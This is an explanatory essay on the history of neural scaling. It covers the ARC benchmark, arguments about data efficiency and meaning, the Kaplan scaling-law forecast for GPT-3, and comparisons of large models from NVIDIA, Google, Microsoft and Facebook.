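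He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Stripped of its weights and technicalities, his formula averages this ratio over all the tasks in some chosen range:

intelligence ~ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The numerator measures how far a task departs from what the system has prepared for. The denominator adds up the relevant knowledge the system started with and the relevant data it has seen. Unlike on a leaderboard, a system that uses ten times the training data to reach the same skill therefore gets a lower score.

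Chollet published a test with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each of its 1,000 puzzles shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules involve only ideas people have from early childhood, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Chollet kept 200 puzzles private and tried to choose puzzles for which nobody could easily generate extra practice material. At least one of three high-IQ volunteers solved each puzzle. He wrote that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to approach the test, and admitted that his claims for it might "prove fully incorrect".

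For several years the results favoured him. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the test, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only about 5% in 2024, despite a huge increase in training. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length before answering, and had included part of ARC's public training set in its training. In July 2026 the foundation verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports its own critique by citing the persistent difficulty of ARC for large networks, but this no longer holds for the original test.

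The third edition, released in March 2026, uses interactive environments that people can solve without instructions. The top score among leading models was 0.5% when the edition was released. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions, and 99.9% with memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

On this record, scaling up the 2020 recipe improved ARC scores very little, while adding a different kind of training improved them a great deal. This is evidence against both the strongest version of the scaling hypothesis and Chollet's suggestion that a solver would probably need a hand-built language of basic operations.

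Whether these scores show intelligence in Chollet's sense is less clear. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the test, finds that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Practice material is also no longer scarce. *Continual-ARC* (2026) uses software that generates new versions of any first-edition training puzzle on demand. It scores models by how much feedback they need over a long stream of tasks, which Chollet had suggested in 2019 as a better measure. Letting models keep notes and programs from earlier tasks did little or nothing to reduce the feedback they needed on unfamiliar ones, though further training helped considerably.

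A sceptic can also reject Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the definition may be tied so closely to one kind of puzzle that the test measures a talent for those puzzles. An ARC score can test Chollet's forecast about what deep learning could do, but not whether efficiency is the right definition of intelligence.

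### A thousand times more text than a child

Tal Linzen, who helped create HANS, made a related complaint about language in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020). He noted that the leaderboards of the day ignored how much text a model had trained on. He estimated that BERT's corpus held 3.3 billion words in October 2018 and that T5's held 130 billion a year later. T5 differed from BERT mainly in scale, and it scored 88.9% on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, more than 20 points above BERT and just below the human score of 89.8%.

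A person hears fewer than 100 million words before adulthood, so T5's corpus was at least 1,300 times larger. Some children learn from far less speech. Tsimane parents in Bolivia spend about a fifteenth as much time talking to their children as highly educated American parents do. A design that learned well from a few tens of millions of words would score below T5 on any leaderboard, so the field might never notice it. *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (2019) had already criticized standard tests for not rewarding efficient learning, and proposed measuring how quickly a model adapts to a new task. Linzen asked for leaderboards with fixed training corpora, some smaller than 100 million words, and for tests given with minimal instruction.

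The usual reply was that children also see and touch the world, so comparing word counts is unfair. Linzen answered that it was unclear whether any plausible amount of other experience could close such a large gap, and that researchers should test this experimentally.

Linzen accepted that large models had considerable value in applications, but questioned whether they brought anyone closer to a machine that learns as people do. He did not predict that scaling would fail. GPT-3, which appeared the same month as his paper, included the few-shot tests he wanted, but it was trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which at the same rough conversion is more than 200,000 times the number of words a person encounters growing up. In 2023, researchers set up the kind of contest Linzen had proposed, the BabyLM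 Challenge, which limited training data to 100 million words or fewer. But the companies building the largest models have had little reason to care about it while more text was available.

### The octopus

The most fundamental objection was that text alone can't teach meaning. The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the dispute to a blog post and a long Twitter argument in 2018. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller set out the objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), which won an award at that year's main computational linguistics conference.

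Bender and Koller define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define meaning as the relation between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. A language model trains only on form, so its data is missing one side of the relation. Bender and Koller conclude that the model therefore has no way to learn the relation.

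"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) imagines two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands connected by an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but is very good at statistics, and after listening long enough it can predict how B will respond to almost anything A sends. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

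The octopus handles small talk well because it has seen plenty of it. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions and asks how B's attempt went. The octopus can't build one and doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it may still pass for B by sending a compliment, as B often has. Finally, A reports being chased by a bear, with only some sticks for defence, and asks what to do. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are and can't work out a plan. Bender and Koller argue that any earlier replies that seemed to make sense did so because A had supplied the meaning.

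The weak point of the octopus thought experiment is that the octopus overhears so little. Two castaways' messages might never mention a bear, whereas the web contains survival guides, hunting stories and physics textbooks. Patterns among the words in all that text reflect patterns in the world, and a good enough statistician might learn a lot from them. Bender and Koller's position is that even a much larger body of text contains only linguistic form. But they also gave a testable example. GPT-2 had failed to complete "Three plus five equals" sensibly, and they argued that no pure language model could solve the problem. GPT-3, published a few weeks before their conference, could already add two-digit numbers almost without error.

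In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training a small Transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They found that the model's internal values encoded which pieces were on which squares, and that when they altered those values, its moves changed to suit the altered board. A network can therefore reconstruct at least a simple world from form alone. Someone who accepts Bender and Koller's definition of meaning can still object that tracking the board doesn't show that the model intends anything by its moves.

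Today's chatbots don't settle whether a model can learn meaning from form alone, because developers also train them on images, human ratings and the results of running code. For an organisation deciding whether to pay for GPT-3, that question mattered less than it seemed. The organisation needed to know whether a model would give good advice in cases like the bear attack, and testing a larger model could answer that.

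## Whether loss would keep falling with size

Before GPT-3, several groups had trained the same kind of model at many sizes, or on many amounts of data, and plotted how its error changed. Their results largely agreed. Error fell smoothly, roughly as a power law, and small runs could be used to predict the error of somewhat larger ones. By January 2020, OpenAI had simple formulas that could be used to forecast GPT-3's loss, but it was uncertain how far past the largest experiment those formulas would hold.

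### Error curves from 2001 and 2017

In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill, of Microsoft Research, trained several programs to choose between words that people often confuse, such as "principle" and "principal", on growing portions of a billion-word corpus. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, later judged that the error had apparently followed a power law as the training data grew. Banko and Brill's programs weren't deep networks, so the pattern may not be specific to deep learning.

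Hestness's group worked at Baidu, where Amodei says he first noticed consistent gains from scale. A 2016 paper that the group cites, with Amodei as first author, gives his recollection some support. In it, a speech recogniser of fixed size made fewer errors as its training data grew, again following a power law.

The group's own study covered four fields. For each field, the researchers took the best published networks and cut the training data into portions, each about twice the size of the last. They then searched for the best network size for each portion and tested the resulting networks on the same held-out examples. The runs used about 50 years of graphics processor time in total. In every field the error fell as a power law of the amount of data, but the exponents differed widely. The last two columns below are calculated from the exponents.

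| Task | Exponent | Cut in error from doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| Image classification | 0.309 | 19% | 9 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 8% | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 6% | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 4% | 39,000 times |

Existing theory mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, which would have meant that progress required far less data. Hestness and colleagues found values between about 0.07 and 0.35 on their main measures and could not explain them. Of the four fields, language modelling had the cleanest curves and the slowest improvement. For the scaling bet, this meant that more text would reliably improve models, but each improvement would require much more of it.

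The study also compared a two-layer LSTM (a recurrent network, common in language work before the Transformer) with a four-layer one. The four-layer model did about 1.5% worse, but as the data grew, both improved at the same rate. A different kind of recurrent network had nearly the same curve. In speech, two systems with little in common shared an exponent of 0.299. Better designs moved the whole curve down without making it steeper, and the researchers had not yet found anything that changed the slope.

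This looks like Sutton's argument in measurable form, since a clever design lowers the loss once while more data keeps lowering it. However, loss in language falls so slowly with more data that a one-time gain matters a lot. At an exponent of 0.066, a design that lowers the loss by 5% helps slightly more than doubling the data, and one that lowers it by 10% helps as much as a fivefold increase.

Hestness and colleagues expected every curve to have three parts. With very little data, a network can only guess. With more data, its error falls as a power law, then levels off at a floor because some errors are unavoidable. They reached the floor on toy problems but on none of the real tasks.

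The researchers did see curves drift above the line at the upper end, starting at about 10% of the dataset for word-level models and about 2% for character-level models. They took this as a sign of poor training settings, and larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. They were probably right, but this explanation makes the law harder to refute. If a curve flattens at the largest size, researchers can always suspect the settings, and they have the least money to test others at that size.

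### Forecasting larger runs from smaller ones

A fitted curve is more convincing if it predicts results that the fit didn't use. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, ran that test in September 2019, using six image datasets and three language ones. Where the Baidu study had varied the data and let the network grow along with it, they varied both separately. Apart from an adjustment for very small runs, their formula was:

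error ≈ a / D^α + b / N^β + c

The first term is the error due to too little data, the second is the error due to too few parameters, and the constant c is the lower limit on the error. If only N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the error levels off at a value that depends on the amount of data.

Rosenfeld and colleagues then fitted the formula only to small runs, with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, and used it to forecast the results of larger ones. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the average error of the forecasts was 4.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. In a similar test on WikiText-103, a language dataset of 100 million words, the average error was 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.7%. They counted overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative, so the two partly cancel in the averages. The standard deviation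 is a better guide to how far off a single forecast might be, and it is still small for language.

The method failed when the small runs were no better than guessing, because they then contained no information about the slope. A more serious limit for anyone planning GPT-3 was how far the forecasts would have to extend. The full-size language model in this test had 41 million parameters, and the forecasts for it came from models 16 times smaller. GPT-3 would be more than 4,000 times larger than that full-size model.

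### OpenAI's laws for size, data and compute

OpenAI already had one sign of its own that larger models would do better. Its GPT-2 paper reported in February 2019 that even the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, still underfitted its training text, meaning it had not yet learned all it could from that text. The finding did not show how much better a larger model would do.

Kaplan and colleagues supplied the estimate eleven months later. They trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They fitted a separate power law for each of the three resources that might limit a model's performance.

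| Limiting resource | Fitted law for the loss, in nats per token | Cut in loss from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% |
| Training tokens | L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20% |
| Compute, in petaflop/s-days | L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11% |

Each law applies only when the other resources are plentiful. For L(N), the researchers trained models of many sizes almost to convergence on the whole dataset. For L(D), they trained one model of about 700 million parameters on smaller and smaller subsets, and ended each run when the loss on unseen text stopped falling. For L(C), they looked for the model size with the lowest loss at each level of compute. The exponents matter more than the large constants, which depend on how the software splits text into tokens and have no deeper meaning.

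Within broad limits, a Transformer's shape had little effect on its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. This was useful to anyone planning a much larger model, because they could choose a reasonable shape without testing alternatives at full size, which would have been too expensive.

The choice of architecture mattered more. The researchers trained LSTMs on the same data with the same 1,024-token context. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers did, but they were worse at later tokens, where a model has more earlier text to draw on. So the finding that design hardly matters applies only to the proportions of a Transformer.

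The models' improvement also extended beyond the collection of web pages they were trained on. Kaplan and colleagues tested them on books, Wikipedia and a general web crawl. The loss on these texts was higher by a roughly constant amount, and it fell in parallel as the models grew. The researchers also saw almost no overfitting on the full dataset, except perhaps in the very largest models.

The researchers chose to leave one-layer models out of the fits because the compute curve has a visible lump where networks go from one layer to two. They also left the largest models out of the fit for L(N) because these had not fully converged. According to the paper, including the excluded models changed the numbers only slightly. Power laws fitted clearly better than the alternatives the researchers tried, such as logarithms.

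### What the compute law forecast for GPT-3

Putting GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days into the compute law takes three steps:

- 3.1 × 10⁸ / 3,640 ≈ 85,200
- the natural logarithm of 85,200 is 11.35, and 0.050 × 11.35 ≈ 0.568
- e^0.568 ≈ 1.76 nats per token, which is a perplexity of about 5.8

Two refinements barely change the answer. Strictly, the law describes runs that adjust the parameters after each small batch of text, which uses the least compute. GPT-3's batches held 3.2 million tokens, and correcting for this with Kaplan and colleagues' formula raises the forecast to about 1.78. Their separate law for predicting loss from model size and the number of training steps gives about 1.77 for GPT-3, which trained for roughly 94,000 steps.

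A different choice of fit would have changed the forecast much more. The paper also contains a cruder compute law, fitted to the raw results without correcting for batch size. Its exponent is 0.057, and it gives a loss of 1.61 nats for GPT-3. The two laws give similar losses within the range of the experiments, but they differ by 0.15 nats at GPT-3's scale. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using the corrected law for predictions, so nobody chose it afterwards to match GPT-3.

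Brown and colleagues plotted GPT-3's loss along with that of its smaller relatives and reported "only a slight (if any) departure from the power-law". Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, give the line fitted to those runs:

L(C) = (3.47 × 10⁸ / C)^0.048

At 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the fitted line gives a loss of 1.73 nats, which may differ slightly from GPT-3's measured loss. The fitted value is 0.03 nats, or about 2%, below the forecast of 1.76. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that retraining a model from a different random start changes its loss by about 0.02 nats.

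The agreement is partly luck, because the two losses were measured on different texts. Kaplan's law predicts loss on web pages that Reddit users had recommended. GPT-3 trained on a broader mix, 60% of it from a filtered web crawl, and its loss was measured on held-out text. It also had 2,048 tokens of context instead of 1,024, which makes prediction easier on average. Kaplan's models and GPT-3 split text into tokens in the same way, so their losses are in the same units, but the difference in text alone could have moved the loss by more than 0.03 in either direction.

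The slope is a fairer test than the level, since changing the text mostly shifts the curve up or down. The forecast exponent was 0.050 and the later fit gave 0.048, so a hundredfold increase in compute should have cut the loss by 21%, and in the GPT-3 series it cut it by 20%. GPT-3's gain over GPT-2 on the Penn Tree Bank confirms that the improvement wasn't just a product of easier test text, though it doesn't test the compute law.

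### How far anyone could trust the line

Kaplan and colleagues' largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so GPT-3 was about 117 times as large. If the smaller model trained for the paper's standard number of steps, it used about 14 petaflop/s-days, and GPT-3 used roughly 270 times as much compute. Researchers could check the slope of the forecast line before training GPT-3, but not whether the line would stay straight over another factor of 270.

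There were decent grounds for expecting loss to keep falling with size. The compute trend already spanned eight orders of magnitude without a visible bend, and the bet on GPT-3 depended on it continuing for a little over two more. Researchers had also found similar curves in other fields, with other networks and in other laboratories.

But a straight line on a graph doesn't show where the trend will end, and nobody had a theory that could predict it. Kaplan and colleagues called the laws for model size and compute "especially mysterious". They compared their results to the gas laws, which physicists used before they could derive them from the motion of molecules, and hoped that someone would find the corresponding theory for language models. The comparison is also a reason for caution in forecasting, because real gases depart from the ideal gas law at high pressure, and nothing in the law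 shows that they will.

The loss curve had to level off somewhere above zero, but when loss is far above that floor, a power law with a floor looks almost the same as one without.

In October 2020, five months after GPT-3, Henighan and colleagues showed how loss behaves near its floor. They trained Transformers to predict images, video and mathematics problems, and in each case the loss fitted a power law plus a constant, which is the floor. For tiny images of 8 by 8 pixels, their formula gives a loss of 3.32 nats at 0.0001 petaflop/s-days and 3.16 at 1 petaflop/s-day. Ten thousand times the compute lowers the loss by only 5%, because the loss is already close to the floor of 3.13. For language, the same increase in compute lowers the loss from 4.00 to 2.57. Even with GPT-3's results, the researchers could not meaningfully estimate the floor for language.

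Kaplan and colleagues' own paper contained a more specific warning. Their recipe for using a larger compute budget put most of it into model size and increased the data only slowly, so at some budget the compute law would predict a lower loss than the data law, L(D), allowed. The essay *The scaling inconsistency* explains why this is impossible. A finite sample contains only so much to learn, so L(D) is the lowest loss that any amount of compute can reach with D tokens.

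"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" put the conflict at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats, and expected its laws to fail at or before that point. It described the point as many orders of magnitude away, but also said the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so the laws might have failed at as little as 1,000 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3, four months later, used 3,640. A careful reader in early 2020 could have concluded that the planned model was already in the range where the forecast might fail.

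The trend didn't break down there. Under the data law, loss can fall as low as 1.64 with 300 billion tokens, so the two laws did not yet conflict at GPT-3's size. Kaplan and colleagues had also conjectured that models would have extracted all the reliable information in text by the crossing point, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the lowest achievable loss. GPT-3's smooth curve didn't support that conjecture, but it didn't rule it out either, because the loss was close to 1.7 and was measured on a different text.

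A moderate bend in the curve would not have mattered much to the decision to build GPT-3. The compute law gives a loss of about 2.33 nats at 14 petaflop/s-days. If the exponent had halved from that point on, GPT-3 would still have reached about 2.03 nats, a clear improvement on anything OpenAI had measured, though only half as large as forecast. GPT-3 would have brought no improvement only if the curve had gone flat immediately after OpenAI's largest experiment, and nothing in the data pointed to that. A fall in loss was therefore a good bet in January 2020, and probably the safest part of the plan.

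### What later work revised and explained

Later fits added the missing floor, a level below which more compute can't reduce the loss. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper estimated it at 1.69 nats per token, but that figure depends on the paper's text and its way of splitting text into tokens, so it isn't directly comparable with GPT-3's 1.73. If there is a floor, a pure power law becomes too optimistic as models approach it. Over the range that mattered for GPT-3, formulas with and without a floor are hard to tell apart.

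The theory took longer and is still incomplete. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a survey of deep-learning theory, warns that a scaling law may summarise results without fully explaining what causes them.

Many researchers now look for the explanation in the statistics of text, which also contain power laws. The best known is Zipf's law, which says that the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) argues that, given certain assumptions, Zipf's law implies that the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length. If the information in the text grows in a similar way, then the loss of a model with limited data, parameters or compute will follow a scaling law. The argument does not explain why the information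 in text should grow like that.

Other theories start from much simpler models than a Transformer. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) doubts that these theories apply to language and proposes training on artificial sequences whose complexity researchers can reduce step by step, to see when the scaling law changes.

The most direct progress has been on the data law. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, state that no earlier theory could predict the exponents for a modern language model trained on real text. They calculate the data exponent from how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict given more of the preceding text. Kaplan and colleagues had already noticed in 2020 that loss falls as a power law with a token's position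 in a passage, and suggested that long-range correlations in language might be the cause.

The new formula has no adjustable constants, and Cagnetta and colleagues report that it closely matches results from models they trained from scratch on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. A laboratory could in principle use it to estimate how much extra data would lower the loss before training any model. But the formula applies only to models limited by a shortage of data, so it would not have given OpenAI the exponents for the model-size and compute laws, which the GPT-3 forecast relied on.

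## What other laboratories' large models showed

When OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020, its largest language model had 1.5 billion parameters, and other companies had already trained larger models. Google had trained a translation model with 6 billion parameters in 2019, and by February 2020 NVIDIA had built a model with 8.3 billion, Google one with 11 billion and Microsoft one with 17 billion. These teams were not trying to test OpenAI's trend line, so their results are an independent check on whether larger models kept improving.

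| Model | Organisation | Sizes compared | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPipe (named after the software used to train it) | Google | 400 million to 6 billion | 25 billion examples of translation between English and 102 other languages |
| Megatron-LM | NVIDIA | 355 million to 8.3 billion | 174 GB of Wikipedia, news, stories and web pages |
| T5 | Google | 60 million to 11 billion | about 1 trillion tokens, mostly filtered web text |
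| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion only | the same type of text as Megatron-LM |

### The two models most like GPT-2

In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) trained three models of GPT-2's design on the same text for the same 300,000 steps. Each processed about 157 billion tokens, or a little over four passes through the text. Microsoft copied the number of steps, batch size and type of text for Turing-NLG, so its model is close to being a fourth in NVIDIA's series.

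Both companies tested their models on WikiText-103 and on LAMBADA, in which a model must predict the last word of a passage and usually needs the whole passage to do so. The Turing-NLG scores come from *bigger is better*, a news item by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

| Model | Parameters | WikiText-103 perplexity (lower is better) | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, small | 355 million | 19.31 | 45.18% |
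| Megatron-LM, medium | 2.5 billion | 12.76 | 61.73% |
| Megatron-LM, large | 8.3 billion | 10.81 | 66.51% |
| Turing-NLG | 17 billion | 10.21 | 67.98% |

Every increase in size improved both scores, and the 8.3-billion-parameter model beat the previous records of 15.79 for perplexity and 63.24% for accuracy. GPT-2 held the accuracy record, on LAMBADA, but OpenAI had raised that score by ruling out very common words as answers, which NVIDIA and Microsoft did not do. The gains from the last increase look poor, though. Microsoft doubled the size of the model, and perplexity fell by 0.6 points while accuracy rose by 1.5 points.

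### Was the curve bending?

Taking the logarithm of the WikiText perplexities turns them into losses, which can be compared with Kaplan and colleagues' laws. In the table below, the size law is L(N) from their paper, which assumes plentiful text. They also fitted a joint law, in which model size and data limit the loss together:

L(N, D) = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.738 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

For D, the table uses 36 billion tokens, the approximate length of NVIDIA's training text.

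| Increase in parameters | Observed cut in loss | Size law | Joint law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355 million to 2.5 billion | 14% | 14% | 12% |
| 2.5 to 8.3 billion | 6.5% | 9% | 6% |
| 8.3 to 17 billion | 2.4% | 5% | 3% |

Beyond 2.5 billion parameters, the gains are smaller than the size law alone predicts, and the last doubling brings less than half the expected gain. The joint law predicts most of that slowdown, because NVIDIA and Microsoft enlarged the model without adding training text. The match is less exact than it looks, since nobody knew how much a model gained from a second or third pass through the same text. If repeated text counts as new, D is 157 billion and the joint law predicts a 4% cut for the last doubling.

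Turing-NLG was probably also slightly better than its scores suggest. Developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) towards the end of training, which tends to improve the model further. NVIDIA lowered it to a fifteenth of its peak. Microsoft planned to lower it over 500,000 steps but stopped training at 300,000, when the rate was still about a third of its peak.

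GPT-3 later scored 76.2% on LAMBADA, about 8 points above Turing-NLG, with ten times the parameters. Between 8.3 and 17 billion parameters, accuracy had been rising at a rate of less than 5 points per tenfold increase, so the slowdown partly reversed. This is consistent with a shortage of text having caused the slowdown, because GPT-3 trained on about twice as many tokens from a much larger collection. It isn't proof, since GPT-3 differed in other ways too.

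The joint law appeared a month before Turing-NLG, so anyone who noticed the disappointing last step in February 2020 could have made the same comparison in an afternoon. The comparison would have shown that the slowdown was no reason to abandon OpenAI's laws, though it would not have confirmed them at 175 billion parameters.

### How to spend four times the compute

Google's T5 team tested whether a larger model is the best use of extra compute, a question the other builders mostly skipped. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) started with a model of 220 million parameters trained on 34 billion tokens. They then used four times the compute in several ways and fine-tuned each result on standard tests. These included GLUE, a collection of language tests, SuperGLUE, a newer and harder collection, and SQuAD,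 which consists of questions about Wikipedia passages.

| Use of the compute | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 83.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |
| Same size, 4 times the steps | 85.3 | 82.5 | 74.7 |
| 2 times the size, 2 times the steps | 86.2 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| 4 times the size, same steps | 85.9 | 83.9 | 78.0 |
| Four separate models, averaged | 84.8 | 83.1 | 71.7 |

All the options helped, and both options with a larger model beat longer training alone. Using the whole increase for a larger model was no better overall than splitting it evenly between model size and training steps. Among single models, the even split scored highest on five of the team's seven measures. Averaging four models worked best for summarisation and two of the three translation tasks but barely improved the SuperGLUE score.

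In a separate run, the team trained the 220-million-parameter model on about a trillion tokens, 32 times its original amount. Its SuperGLUE score rose by only 2.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the model that was four times larger. But the smaller model's original training had already included about 155 tokens per parameter, plenty for its size. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for favoring size over data in a model like GPT-3, which would be trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter.

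The team also measured how much its other design choices mattered by comparing two models trained on a trillion tokens each. T5's own 220-million-parameter version, which used a better training task and several other changes, scored 75.6 on SuperGLUE, against 73.9 for the plain version. Raffel and colleagues concluded that scale was not the only reason for T5's success.

They then trained the full series, in which each model had 3.5 to 3.9 times as many parameters as the one before. This makes the gains easier to compare than NVIDIA's.

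| Parameters | SuperGLUE | Gain | English to German translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 63.3 | – | 26.7 |
| 220 million | 76.2 | 12.9 | 30.9 |
| 770 million | 82.3 | 6.1 | 32.0 |
| 3 billion | 86.4 | 4.1 | 31.8 |
| 11 billion | 88.9 | 2.5 | 32.1 |

The gains on SuperGLUE shrink at every step, but they had to, because the score can't exceed 100 and the human score is 89.8. With so little room left for improvement, SuperGLUE is a poor test of whether the benefits of scaling are running out.

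The lack of improvement in translation is harder to explain away. On English to German, the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, stopped improving at 770 million parameters, below the previous record of 33.8. English to Romanian was flat from 220 million parameters onwards, about ten points below the record. Raffel and colleagues suspected that part of the cause was the unlabelled text, which was all in English. They also noted that most of the best rival systems used machine translation to create extra training examples. If they were right, a further fourteenfold increase in parameters did not make up for the missing data.

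### A translation model with six billion parameters

The clearest warning of a slowdown came from Google's translation models. In a 2019 revision of *GPipe* (2018), Huang, Cheng and colleagues described training Transformers of several sizes, each to translate between English and 102 other languages. Increasing the model from 400 million to 1.3 billion parameters helped a great deal in every language. Increasing it to 3 and then 6 billion helped further, especially for languages with a lot of training data, but the team reported "diminishing returns".

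The comparison appears only as a graph, so the size of the last gain is hard to judge. The number of parameters also grew by a smaller factor at each step (3.3, then 2.3, then 2), so the gains would have shrunk even if each doubling had brought the same improvement.

The 6-billion-parameter model still beat 350-million-parameter models trained separately on each of 100 language pairs. This was a good result for a company that wanted one system to cover many languages, regardless of the shape of the scaling curve.

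Huang and colleagues also found that performance depended on more than parameter count. They built two models with 1.3 billion parameters each, one deep and one wide. The two performed about equally well on languages with plenty of data, but the deep one did far better on languages with little. In another experiment, they increased the batch size from 260,000 tokens to 4 million without changing the model's size. The loss on German–English fell from 2.58 to 2.46, and the BLEU score rose by 1.8 points. If the number of steps stayed the same, the model was also trained on about 15 times as much text with the larger batches.

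### A wider BERT that did worse

In *ALBERT*, however, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that a larger model could be worse at language tasks. They doubled the width of BERT-Large, which has 24 layers, from 1,024 to 2,048. The resulting model had about 1.3 billion parameters and performed worse than the original. They asked, "Is having better NLP [natural language processing] models as easy as having larger models?"

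Shoeybi and colleagues traced the problem to the order of two operations inside each layer. One adds the layer's input back to its output, and the other rescales the numbers to keep them in a manageable range. Reordering these operations made training stable, and the 1.3-billion-parameter version then outperformed the smaller one. A 3.9-billion-parameter version did better still.

The wider BERT's problem was its training, not a limit to scaling. NVIDIA's team showed this by changing the suspected cause, after which the improvement returned. Hestness and colleagues had suspected that training problems also explained their own drifting curves. The Google translation team's deeper models were unstable too, and the team fixed this with smaller starting values and a cap on extreme outputs.

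This is reassuring about scaling in principle, but less so for someone about to train a model a hundred times larger than their previous largest, because a design can work well at one size and fail at the next for a reason nobody has thought to look for. NVIDIA could show the fault and the fix on models of 336 and 752 million parameters, which were cheap to retrain, but a fault that first appeared at 100 billion parameters would be much more expensive to find.

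Lan and colleagues tried a different remedy for the wider BERT, making all the layers share one set of parameters. Their largest model was four times as wide as BERT-Large but had only 235 million parameters, against 334 million. After the same number of steps, it averaged 88.7 on five tests, compared with 85.2 for BERT-Large. But it took about three times as long to train, because sharing parameters reduces the memory a model uses but not the arithmetic. When they trained BERT-Large for roughly the same time, its average rose to 87.2, closing more than half of the gap.

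The model that performed better had fewer parameters but used more compute per token. Lan and colleagues also doubled the number of layers in their largest model from 12 to 24, which increased its compute but left its performance about the same. They did not explain why.

### How much of the progress came from size

RoBERTa makes it harder to compare models from different laboratories. Yinhan Liu and colleagues at Facebook argued in 2019 that Google had trained BERT for too short a time. They kept the size of BERT-Large, trained it for much longer on more text, and dropped one of its two training tasks. RoBERTa had 16 times as much pretraining as BERT according to Raffel and colleagues' figures, or 8 times as much according to the token counts in the GPT-3 paper.

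The effect was large. On RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from English exams for Chinese school pupils, BERT-Large scored 72.0% and RoBERTa scored 83.2%. The extra text and the change of task may explain part of the gain. Lan and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, with the same model and text. When they trained BERT-Large for 400,000 steps instead of 125,000, its RACE score rose from 73.9% to 77.3%.

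NVIDIA's BERT-style models help separate the effect of better training from the effect of size. The smallest, about the size of BERT-Large, scored 83.0% on RACE after processing half as many tokens as RoBERTa. The largest, with 3.9 billion parameters, was nearly 12 times the size and scored 89.5%. Better training at about the same size had therefore added 11 points to BERT-Large's score, and the increase in size added 6.5 more. The later points may have been harder to gain, so this doesn't show that training matters more. But crediting size with the whole rise from BERT-Large to NVIDIA's largest model would overestimate its effect by a factor of more than two.

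### How the builders and Gwern Branwen read the results

The researchers who built these models were mostly encouraged. Shoeybi and colleagues called further increases in scale "a promising line of investigation". Raffel and colleagues considered it unsurprising but important that larger models tend to perform better, and wrote that cheaper hardware might keep scaling worthwhile. But they also listed the inconvenience of large models as a problem for future research, asked for methods that do well with cheaper models, and doubted that filling gaps in a trillion tokens of text was an efficient way to teach a model general knowledge.

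Microsoft made the strongest practical claim, that larger models trained on more diverse text need fewer examples to learn a new task, so one large shared model is more efficient than a new model for each task. As evidence, it reported that Turing-NLG, after a few thousand examples of answering questions directly, beat an older recurrent system that had gone through the full set several times. But the older system differed in design as well as size. A fair test of size would have used a smaller Transformer with the same pretraining.

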